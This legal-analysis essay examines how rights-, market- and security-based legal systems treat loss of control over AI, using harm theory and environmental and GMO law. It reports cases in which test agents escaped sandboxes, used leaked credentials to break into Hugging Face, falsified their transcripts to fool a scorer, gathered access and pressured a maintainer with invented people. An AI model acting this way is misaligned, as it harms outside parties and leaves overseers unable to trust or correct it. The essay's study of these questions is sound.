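# Loss of control over AI in legal systems built on rights, markets or state security

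## Three legal approaches and what each counts as harm

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when an AI system acts outside the direction of those responsible for it and they cannot readily correct or stop it. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised the possibility in the early days of computing, but lawmakers addressed it much later. In 2025, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed loss of control among the risks that developers should assess, and California required developers of the most capable models to report it as a safety incident.

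Loss of control over AI is hard to fit into law. Most legal rules respond to harm done to someone, but an AI system that copies itself or hides its conduct may endanger people in general without injuring anyone a court could name. Legal systems also differ in what they count as harm. European courts and regulators tend to look for an infringed right, American ones for an uncompensated loss or a market failure, and Chinese authorities for a threat to the state and public order.

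### Loss of control, replication and power-seeking

No definition of loss of control is generally accepted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the science, uses the term only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also requires "no clear path to regaining control". The European code defines it more broadly, as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

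Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that whether an event counts as loss of control depends a good deal on how the definition is worded. They cite an AI coding system that wiped an entire production database, the live data of a running service, after being explicitly told to change nothing. That event plausibly meets the European definition, but it falls outside the stricter ones because people easily regained control. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from open sources, called the term "poorly defined to date". Read literally, the term covers even a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails.

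Stix and colleagues therefore prefer degrees to a threshold. Deviation causes some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult and expensive to contain. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. They used economic cost to estimate the severity and persistence of events on this scale, and drew the line for a national-level event at about $1.4 billion. In 130 works, they found only twelve scenarios concrete enough for a cost estimate. They concede that money may not be a perfect measure. It also has a drawback familiar from compensation law: an AI system that operates outside human control for a month without causing financial loss scores close to zero, even if it nearly caused serious harm.

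Autonomous replication, a behaviour that comes up often in this field, means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps those copies running without human help. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, with some code to run it. To replicate, a system has to access that file, obtain a machine powerful enough to run it, move the file there and keep the machine running. Obtaining the machine may mean passing a cloud provider's identity checks. Once a copy is running elsewhere, shutting down the original does not stop the copy.

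Power-seeking means that an AI system acquires more money, computing power, access or influence than anyone intended it to need for its task. The argument that AI systems will seek power doesn't assume they are ambitious. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system that pursues a goal persistently enough will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these things help with almost any goal.

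Uuk and colleagues also graded the evidence from 19 studies of eight relevant properties, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". Deception got the same grade, with the broadest support of the eight. They called replication "speculative" because the two studies of it had opposite results. The grades describe the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of losing control, and they cover systems only up to mid-2025, which are well behind those in use at the end of 2026. Uuk and colleagues also observe that researchers may never be able to demonstrate the most dangerous behaviour under realistic conditions, because a responsible laboratory would not let it happen. This matters especially to lawyers, because a regulator who waits for such proof may not get it until control has already been lost.

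### Harm, risk, damage and standing

Lawyers distinguish between these words, which are interchangeable in ordinary speech, and the distinctions determine who can act when a system is out of control.

Harm is a setback to an interest, such as health, property or privacy. *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (Sylvia Lu, 2025), a study of American, European and Japanese law, adds the usual comparison that harm leaves an interest worse off than it would otherwise have been. Risk is the possibility of harm, weighed by its likelihood and severity. Someone who drives through a sleeping village at twice the speed limit and meets nobody has created a risk but done no harm in the ordinary sense, though some philosophers hold that imposing a risk on people already harms them.

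Damage is narrower than harm. It is the loss a claimant must prove to receive compensation, usually bodily injury, property loss or another kind of loss that the law lists. A villager kept awake by the engine has been harmed, but probably has not suffered damage. Standing is the right to bring a claim before a court, and it usually requires that the matter affect the claimant personally. A resident of the next village who was outraged only on principle would lack standing, so the court would not consider the question of damage.

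The police can still fine the driver, because the legislature has forbidden the speed itself. This is regulation, which imposes duties in advance, such as a speed limit, a test or a report to an authority. Officials can punish a breach whether or not it causes a loss. Compensation, by contrast, shifts the cost of a loss to the person responsible after it has occurred. A court can sometimes order a person to stop doing something before a loss occurs, but the applicant must still show a right to ask for the order.

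Compensation can prevent some accidents, because a company that expects to pay for them will spend money on avoiding them. This incentive weakens when the possible loss is more than the company could pay, and it disappears when no claimant could prove damage. Both problems can arise with loss of control over AI.

### Three models of regulation

In *Digital Empires* (2023), Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, sorted the leading ways of regulating technology into three models. What each model protects gives a fair idea of what its judges and officials will recognise as harm, though Bradford was writing about the digital economy at large (platforms, personal data, competition, online speech) and the models are not a theory of harm.

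The European Union, in her account, has a rights-driven model. It is based on fundamental rights and a fair marketplace, and governments must steer technology to uphold both. The typical wrong is an infringement, as when a company collects intimate data without permission, even if the person loses no money. But a right has a holder, and this makes loss of control difficult to treat as an infringement, because it is hard to say whose right an AI model infringes by running on a server that nobody knows about.

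The American model is market-driven and centres on free speech, a free internet and incentives to innovate, with a limited role for government. On this view, intervention needs a justification. The natural ones are a loss that the responsible party has not compensated, or a market failure, such as buyers being unable to tell what they were buying. Bradford notes that Americans still expect the government to step in to protect national security.

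China's model is state-driven. The government seeks technological dominance while maintaining social harmony and control over what citizens communicate. The typical harm is a threat to the state or public order. No individual needs to be injured, since the state can treat itself as the injured party. Of the three models, this one therefore makes it easiest to recognize a danger without a victim. But officials may judge a danger by its effect on the government's control over society, and overlook one that leaves that control intact.

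These three approaches to harm are based on rights, markets and security. Real legal systems mix them. Bradford concedes that the United States does not always put markets first, that the Chinese state does not control everything, and that Europe sometimes puts other aims ahead of rights.

One critic, Aziz Huq (2025), goes further in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*. He fairly reads her as describing central tendencies, but objects that such a claim is hard to refute because its defender can grant every counter-example and still assert the tendency. He takes his counter-examples from what governments do rather than what they say. The United States has long funded research that its technology companies depend on. In 2022 Congress authorised about $39 billion in incentives for making computer chips at home, and in 2024, on security grounds, it ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the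 app or face a ban. European law was always a project of building markets, and its enforcement lags behind the text. Five years after the EU's data protection regulation took effect, national authorities had yet to decide some 85% of the complaints before them. On privacy, Huq finds transatlantic differences "of emphasis, not kind". He does accept that the Chinese model is distinctive.

Tuchtfeld (2025), in *It's Worth to Look Beyond the Empires*, thinks the market-driven label no longer fits the United States. He sees in the second Trump administration an "odd variant" of the state-driven model, which relies less on legal compulsion than on companies obeying in advance. He also objects that dividing the world into three empires leaves out Brazil, whose Supreme Court confronted the platform X, and India, which built its own public digital infrastructure.

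Huq argues persuasively that the labels describe rhetoric better than conduct. They still help us guess which legal tool a lawyer in each place will use first. Because these systems mix approaches, an American security power or a European market rule may cover an event that the dominant approach in that system would miss.

Lu's article, published in its final form as *Regulating AI Harms* in January 2026, compares the American and European ideas of harm more directly. She examines how algorithms affect privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. She calls the American approach "legal consumerism" because it protects people as consumers. It relies mostly on existing statutes and intervenes only when AI does people tangible harm. She calls the European approach "legal fundamentalism", after fundamental rights. European lawmakers write new rules in advance and impose heavier duties for more serious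 risks.

Lu finds both the American and EU approaches inadequate. American courts have been reluctant to recognise injuries that are intangible or lie in the future. The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, bans manipulative systems only where significant harm is reasonably likely, so it allows slight manipulation repeated many times. She argues that such practices also harm groups and society as a whole, and that a legal system that looks at one person or one product at a time will undercount these victims.

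This almost covers the problem of loss of control. The harms Lu describes are small and widely spread. Each user loses a little privacy or independence of judgement, and an investigator with enough data could in principle add up the losses. If a model copies itself to a server and does nothing further, there may be no such losses to add up. Lu expressly excludes existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people in all areas). Her third country is Japan, so the comparison does not cover a security-based system either.

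### Four test cases

How far an AI system can slip from control before anyone has a complaint differs across four cases. In all four, nobody told the system to act as it did. If its developer could also end the episode with some effort after finding out, none of the four would be loss of control on the strictest definitions. The European code's wording could still cover them all.

In the **copying case**, a model places a working copy of itself on a rented server and does nothing more. The server's owner has been paid, and no customer has lost data. The developer has arguably lost something, since it cannot guard the weights on that server, but it is also the party responsible for the model, so it would have to sue itself. Everyone else faces only a risk, from a second copy that nobody is watching. If the rent was paid with a stolen credit card, the cardholder would be a victim of theft,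 but the theft would not change how dangerous the copy is.

In the **concealment case**, the model misleads its developer's monitoring, for example by giving a false account of its actions or disabling a log. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception by its effects, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and assumes nothing about whether the system is conscious. The developer is deceived by that definition, but it is less clear whether it is a victim. It has lost no money and, until it discovers the deception, does not know it has anything to complain about. If it passes the false results on to customers or a regulator, they will rely on them too, still without any damage they could claim for. The deception does, however, remove the ability to notice the next problem in time.

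In the **accumulation case**, the model gathers money and computing power through lawful transactions. It sells services, trades, rents machines and pays its bills. Every party it deals with gets what it bargained for and may well be better off. A competitor who now pays more for scarce computing power faces ordinary competition, which courts do not treat as a wrong. Even the risk is hard to pin down, because it comes from many fair bargains taken together, rather than from small harms that add up, as in Lu's case. Of the four cases, this is probably the hardest for a legal system to recognize, and the one where a regulator would have the most trouble saying when to step in.

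In the **break-in case**, the model enters another company's systems without permission, as happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That company is an identifiable victim. It has to investigate, repair its systems and perhaps warn its customers, who may also be victims if the intruder read their data. Courts know how to assess these costs, and the company would have little trouble showing standing. But the damages would cover only the harm from the intrusion, which would be the same if a human had broken in. A court could award them in full without making the developer any better able to direct or stop its model.

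## Recorded cases of AI systems acting outside control, and who was affected

The Hugging Face break-in has the fullest public record of the four test cases. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Both companies have published accounts, and OpenAI let outside researchers examine part of the evidence. The break-in was one stage of a longer episode, during most of which hardly anyone outside OpenAI had grounds for complaint.

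OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran the models as agents, which use a computer and work through a task without supervision. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no open connection to the internet. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI names two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, now publicly available, and an internal research model it had trained to be highly persistent. Both ran with reduced safeguards because the test was meant to find the limits of their ability.

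### May to early July 2026

The trouble began on 12 May, during ordinary training, when an agent left a note asking for a file it could not reach. It left the note on an internal service that OpenAI's agents shared for downloading software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both developments at about that time, but the leaders responsible for security incidents did not realize how significant they were.

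On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and its message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

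Up to this point, the only measurable loss was the temporary failure of one of OpenAI's internal services. No outsider could have sued over that, or known about it unless OpenAI chose or had a duty to report it. Yet this was when intervening would have been easiest. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Some of the activity at this stage was external. On 13 May an agent searched Hugging Face with a user's access token, a kind of password, that had been exposed online. On 26 May agents used six such tokens to create a project on the site, and one agent ran a small application there. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion. The tokens' owners might have had a complaint about unauthorised use, but they would have struggled to prove a loss.

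### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and rebuilt their message board the same day. Some reasoned that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test. On 10 July one of them found 14 exposed user credentials for the site and shared them with the others. Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and by the next day they had administrator-level access to parts of those systems. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

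The best count of the agents comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, each of them one run of a model on one task. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of those in the attack were runs of the internal research model. A court would probably treat these 700 agents as two models run by one operator.

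Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ because they count from different starting points. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, which draws on Hugging Face's forensic record, reports that the agents were inside the company's systems for about two and a half days. In the same record, the whole campaign, including the escape from the sandbox, lasted four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI's account starts a day earlier, with the return to the internet. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that Hugging Face logged some 17,600 actions over the campaign, most of which failed.

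Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Some users were still affected, because the agents downloaded a private file from one user's account and copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

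The attack also affected several other parties. The agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, and used it as a base. Modal confirmed that its own platform was intact, and Hugging Face corrected early reports that the agents had entered Modal's systems. OpenAI (2026), in a notice first published on 21 July and later updated, reported that the agents had accessed four accounts on four other services. They only read two of the accounts, and used the other two to relay traffic and store data. OpenAI's own customers lost no data. California has since sued over the intrusion, although the state's AI statute did not cover it.

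### How long OpenAI took to find out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, on the basis of a conference talk by OpenAI staff.)

On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from other test runs, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's agents were probably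 responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the delay as a week. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts it at about ten days. Both can be right, because seven days passed between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery of it, and ten between the break-in on 11 July and the public admission. The discovery came nine days after the break-in.

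A longer interval may matter more to a regulator, the almost eight weeks between the internal team's first sight of the message board and the discovery that agents had attacked another company. In its first notice, OpenAI said that its security team had found the activity internally. This was at best partly true, since the alert concerned a different set of runs and Hugging Face supplied the link. If a law had required companies to report an incident within a set number of days of discovering it, the reporting period for the intrusion would not have begun until 20 July.

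### Why the agents did it

OpenAI attributes the incident to the models trying to complete their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that cheated to get a better score and rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

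OpenAI first reported that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

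The same mistaken belief led agents to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, all from small-scale trials. The agents meant to deceive a scoring program and showed no sign of wanting to deceive people. But people rely on those transcripts to find out what an agent did, so this comes close to the concealment case.

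OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This was power-seeking as a means to an end, which Uuk and colleagues would expect of a persistent system. None of these cases is evidence of a model that seeks power for its own sake.

The agents also did not escape permanently. The models ran on OpenAI's computers and worked through outside machines from there, so Hugging Face could cut them off and OpenAI could end the runs. OpenAI reported that the research model's whole family had been shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. On Stix and colleagues' proposed scale, the episode probably counts as deviation, since people contained it without enormous expense.

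Some security specialists doubt that the models deserve most of the attention. Jake Williams, quoted in Tom's Hardware, called the episode a control failure, arguing that a model able to do these things was never fully contained. Lawyers will recognise the question of whether to blame a dangerous thing or its careless keeper, and the decision to let the June run continue favours blaming the keeper.

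Public information about who was harmed comes mostly from the two companies, because the independent investigation cannot settle the question. Its scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach, and nearly all the transcripts came from the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though the investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. To get through the volume of text, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

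### Other incidents in testing

Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Claude was told that there was no internet access and was given no limits on where it could go, so it treated the real systems it met as part of the exercise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classes this as unauthorised acquisition of resources. Mistaking a real system for part of a test is a more innocent explanation than most, but the hack affects the system's owner in the same way.

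In late July, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations during a hacking exercise run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and the actions occurred in 10 of those runs, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

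AISI does not regard this as an escape, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm. The incident had identifiable targets, including a person whom an agent tried to deceive, but probably caused no damage for which any of them could claim. Legally, this makes it almost the reverse of the events at OpenAI in May and June.

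The evidence on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is much thinner. Reuters reported in one line of The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that the model had bypassed an AISI testing sandbox in August. AISI's own incident was separate and involved American models. Forkast, a news site, describes the Kimi K3 case as a dispute over settings. Frontier Security, which reported the finding, wants the sandbox to come with tighter defaults, while AISI says it expects evaluators to configure the sandbox for their own risks. On that account, Kimi K3 got through a gap that a more careful set-up might have closed. That would still be a failure of containment, but it is weak evidence about what the model can do against proper defences.

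*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK's AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders. The model was following instructions, and the assessment reports no escape.

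Kimi K3 complicates the copying case. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights in late July, and once weights are public, anyone may run a copy. The developer then no longer has secret weights to protect, and an unexplained copy on a rented server would look like any other copy.

### Tests of autonomous replication

In the July intrusion, the agents moved tools, credentials and data between machines, but the published accounts do not describe a model copying its own weights. Evidence on self-replication comes from tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts how models released since 2023 have performed on simplified self-replication tasks and on more basic skills that replication would require.

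Such scores are hard to turn into a probability, because a model that does well on most of the tasks may still fail at one necessary step, and then no copy survives. A simplified task also leaves out some obstacles that a real attempt would meet.

Tests of ability also don't show whether a model would try to replicate without being asked. The July incident is indirectly relevant because agents obtained credentials, took over outside machines and kept a channel open to them without instructions from any person. A model would need to do much the same to set up a copy of itself. On 19 July agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI has since tightened access to its model weights.

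## Wrongs that need no victim in theory and in existing law

In the copying case, the people whom the model might injure have so far faced only a risk. Philosophers of law disagree about whether facing a risk is itself a harm. If it is, everyone within reach of the copy is already a victim whom courts can protect. Otherwise, a legislature needs another reason to forbid the copying. Legislatures have often found such a reason. For example, driving drunk, running a nuclear reactor without a licence and letting a foreign animal escape into the wild can be offences even when nobody gets hurt.

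### Whether exposure to risk is a harm

Most of this debate starts from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, he defines harming someone as blocking or thwarting one of their interests. People have an interest in whatever they stand to gain or lose by. Wanting something isn't enough, so a football fan who has placed no bet usually has no interest, in this sense, in the team's victory. Health and enough money are "welfare interests", which people need whatever else they want from life.

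Feinberg adds that natural events can defeat an interest, but only human beings can invade one. On this view, an AI model that injures someone is closer to a natural event than to a human wrongdoer, unless a person's intention or carelessness led to the injury.

In later work Feinberg added the usual comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Stephen Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, thinks this is the wrong comparison. He cites an American case in which two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. On Feinberg's test, whoever set one of the fires did the owner no harm, because the house would have burned anyway. Perry instead compares the owner's position before and after the fire. The choice of test could matter for AI, because a developer whose model escaped might well argue that a competitor's model would have escaped within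 months.

A risk that never materializes is the harder problem. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, imagines a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate as the target. The gun does not fire, and she never does it again. If the housemate never finds out, nearly everyone would still agree that the woman acted wrongly, but it is less clear that she harmed anyone.

*Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein 2003) argues that risk is itself a harm. As Bowen explains the argument, people want not to be at risk, and a person's life goes worse when others frustrate her wants. The housemate is therefore worse off even though she slept through it. The argument would apply to the copying case, since most people would presumably prefer that no AI system ran unsupervised on a server nobody knew about.

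Bowen replies that people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury. A man who hopes for snow so that he can ski gains nothing from the snow if he never goes skiing. Likewise, the housemate loses nothing when a risk she would have objected to causes no injury.

Bowen also makes an arithmetical objection to the view that exposure to a risk is a harm in proportion to the danger. Suppose an electric shock does 100 units of harm, and someone exposes one person to a 50% chance of it and another to a 25% chance. On this view, the first has suffered 50 units of harm and the second 25 before any shock occurs. If both then get the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, although they received the same shock. Finkelstein answers that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, which leaves both at 100. But then the shock made the first person only 50 units worse off than if she had escaped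 it, and the second 75, so the same shock did different amounts of harm.

Perry reaches a similar conclusion by ranking interests. He counts bodily safety, health, privacy and property among a person's core interests. The interest in not being at risk is secondary because it matters only as a way to protect the core ones. A risk that never materialises does not damage the core interests, so on this view it does no harm.

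In earlier work Perry also pointed out that a probability often describes what observers don't know. The usual illustration is *Hotson*, a 1987 English case about a boy whose hip injury a hospital failed to diagnose. The trial judge found a 75% chance that the hip was already beyond saving and awarded a quarter of the full damages for the lost chance. The House of Lords overturned the award because, on the balance of probabilities, the fall had already put the hip beyond saving. Likewise, an estimate that an escaped copy has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster may reflect the investigators' ignorance more than anything about the copy.

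Perry thinks a person can have a right not to be put at risk, even though a breach of it does no harm, because respecting that right usually prevents injuries. He compares this to trespass, where a landowner can object to a stranger crossing an empty field even if the stranger leaves no trace.

In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), John Oberdiek argues that being exposed to a risk is itself a loss. Someone who lays a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, whether or not anyone steps in it. Imposing a risk similarly reduces people's autonomy by leaving them fewer safe options. In a review for the law journal Jotwell, Anthony Sebok objects that risk limits people's options only metaphorically. Bowen adds that the theory fits the roulette case badly, because the sleeping housemate was not choosing anything. It also leaves out babies, he argues, since they are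 not yet autonomous but it is plainly wrong to endanger them.

Oberdiek concedes that a trap in a remote forest does not reduce the autonomy of someone living in a city. An inert copy of an AI on an unknown server seems much like that trap. Unlike the trap, it could reach people wherever they have a connection, but until it does, it is hard to name an option that anyone has lost.

Perry and Bowen seem to have the stronger argument. Their view is also more useful for the copying case, because the reason for forbidding a risk does not depend on finding someone the risk has already hurt. Compensation law has mostly tied the two together. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2023, a different Perry) collects statements by scholars who treat harm as a general feature of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and argues for dropping the harm requirement from negligence.

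### Harm to society

Another way to find a victim is to look beyond individuals. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm that AI can cause, and its first example is face recognition. If a biased system leads the police to treat a person of colour unfairly, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to everyone the system treats this way. Everyone, including people the system will never scan, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and societal harm is harm to that shared interest.

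She gives three reasons why lawsuits by individuals tend not to address societal harm. People often do not know that an AI system has affected them. Even if they know, the effect on each person may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. They may also have consented in return for some convenience, without considering how their consent affects others. The first reason applies most strongly in the copying case, where even the developer may not know. The second also applies, because each person's share of the risk is tiny.

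The shared interest in the copying case is presumably that somebody can stop any dangerous AI system that is running. Whether a single inert copy harms that interest depends on Perry's distinction, now applied to society as a whole. In his terms the interest is secondary, because people value the ability to stop AI systems as a way to protect their lives, livelihoods and institutions. Smuha counts the breach of a right as harm, so she could answer that the copy has already harmed society, while on Perry's stricter usage it has only put society at risk.

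Her remedies, which work on either view, come from environmental law, where legislators faced a similar difficulty with rivers and air. They include compulsory impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring, and rights to obtain information and go to court without showing individual harm. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, agrees that the two kinds of harm are alike in structure. Both are hard to measure and to trace to a cause, and both may consist of future danger rather than present injury.

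### Endangerment and attempts

Criminal law has long punished people for near misses. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian on the pavement without the pedestrian noticing. In most countries the driver has committed a crime, whether or not the risk itself harmed the pedestrian.

Endangerment offences, which do not require anyone to be harmed, take two forms that German lawyers call concrete and abstract. For the concrete form, a prosecutor must prove that the conduct put someone in actual danger, as when a drunk driver almost hits a cyclist. The abstract form requires proof only of the conduct, because the legislature has already judged it generally dangerous. Driving while unfit through drink is therefore an offence in Germany even on an empty road. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for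 state legislatures, has a broad offence of reckless endangerment, which covers anyone who recklessly does something that places or may place another person in danger of death or serious injury. The state prosecutes all these offences, and the penalty is a fine or imprisonment.

The copying case would probably fall outside both the concrete form and the American offence. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at the developer knew of and disregarded a substantial risk of death or serious injury, and an idle copy is several steps away from causing either. An abstract offence would fit much better because it would apply whether or not the copy ever did anything, but it would have to name the conduct in advance, such as running a highly capable model without specified containment.

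The law of attempts can punish someone who harms no one, such as a gunman who misses, but it depends on intention. In England a prosecutor must prove that the defendant meant to commit the full offence and took a step that was "more than merely preparatory". In the copying case, nobody at the developer meant the model to leave. The model may have behaved as though it had a plan, but a court cannot try it. Even if a court convicted the developer, the conviction would not switch off the server.

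### Licensing

Under a licensing system, the wrong is acting without permission. Nobody in Britain may install or operate a nuclear reactor on a site without a licence for it. To convict someone who does, a prosecutor has to prove only that the reactor was there and the licence was not. It is no defence that the reactor was safe. The regulator can attach conditions to a licence, inspect the site and order work to stop. (How much danger a licence may leave is a separate question, which Germany's Constitutional Court has had to answer for nuclear power.)

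Kaminski places licensing at the strict end of what she calls risk regulation, in which an expert agency tries to reduce dangers across society, and self-regulation at the lenient end. She found in 2023 that proposals for AI law clustered near the lenient end and relied heavily on companies assessing the impact of their own systems.

In the copying case, a licence to run the model at the developer's own data centre would not cover a rented server elsewhere, so the copy would be running unlawfully from the start. It is less clear who would be breaking the law, since the server's owner rented out the machine in good faith and the developer did not choose to run the model there. A statute would have to make the developer answerable for every copy, or at least for every copy that got out through a failure of containment. A regulator also has to find an unlicensed activity before it can stop it,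 and a copy of a model that takes up a small part of a building full of similar machines is harder to find than a reactor.

A licence may be more valuable for what it requires before anything escapes. OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet without permission about six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. If a licence had required OpenAI to stop testing and tell the regulator whenever agents left their sandbox, the company would have been in breach as soon as it continued testing. The regulator could then have acted without a complaint from anyone outside the company.

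### Acting for nature that nobody owns

When a licensed activity causes harm, someone must still put it right, but wild birds or a polluted river may have no owner who can sue. The EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 gives the task to a public authority. The authority must show a measurable adverse change to protected species and habitats, water or land, or an imminent threat of one, and must connect it to a business. For listed dangerous activities, including releasing genetically modified organisms, it need not prove that the business was at fault.

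The business must then prevent the damage or repair it, and normally pays the cost. Repair aims to return nature to the condition it would have been in without the damage. If that is impossible, the business may have to improve a similar site elsewhere. It must also make up for what nature loses in the meantime. The directive gives private parties no right to compensation, but people affected by the damage and environmental organisations can ask the authority to act and challenge its refusal in court.

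The copying case does not meet the first requirement of the current text, because a copy on a server changes no habitat, river or soil. The arrangement could still serve as a model. An authority could order the developer to find and delete the copy, or do so itself and bill the developer. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the victim, had to do most of the clean-up.

It would be hard to decide when repair is complete. An ecologist can compare a bird count with an earlier survey, but a developer that has deleted one copy cannot easily prove that there is no second one.

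### Organisms that escape

Rules on releasing organisms come closest to the copying case, because they deal with things that can multiply once they are out. Under *Part VI Genetically Modified Organisms* of Britain's *Environmental Protection Act 1990*, the mere presence of even one modified organism counts as damage to the environment if it has escaped from a person's control and is "capable of causing harm" to living things. Someone who keeps modified organisms must either notify the government or hold its consent, depending on the case.

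European law adds duties for governments. Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), nobody may release a modified organism for a trial until the national authority has agreed in writing. If a release happens without authorisation, the state must end it, begin remedial action if necessary, and inform the public, the European Commission and the other member states. These duties apply without anyone having to prove an injury, and a government that does nothing is itself in breach. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's summary, also titled *Directive 2001/18/EC*, a state may provisionally restrict a product that already has consent for sale if it has come to regard the product as a risk.

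Separate rules apply to organisms meant to stay in a laboratory. Ireland's *Genetically Modified Organisms Regulations, 1994* defined an accident as a significant, unintended release that "could present an immediate or delayed hazard" to health or the environment. That definition nearly describes an AI model getting out of its test environment.

Laws on invasive species cover ordinary animals and plants in much the same way. In Britain it is an offence to release certain foreign animals into the wild or let them escape, though a keeper who took all reasonable steps has a defence. A 2014 EU regulation requires member states to report the early appearance of a listed species without delay and to begin eradicating it within three months. Once a species has spread widely, states must manage it instead, because eradication is no longer realistic.

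If a statute used the same words for AI models, the authority in the copying case would have to prove that the developer had kept the model contained, that a copy was running outside the containment and that the model was capable of causing harm. Tests of the model's abilities could prove the last point. It would not matter what the model was trying to do or whether the server owner was satisfied with the rent. The authority would have to get the server shut down, look for further copies and warn other countries. No other body of law discussed here addresses the copying case so directly.

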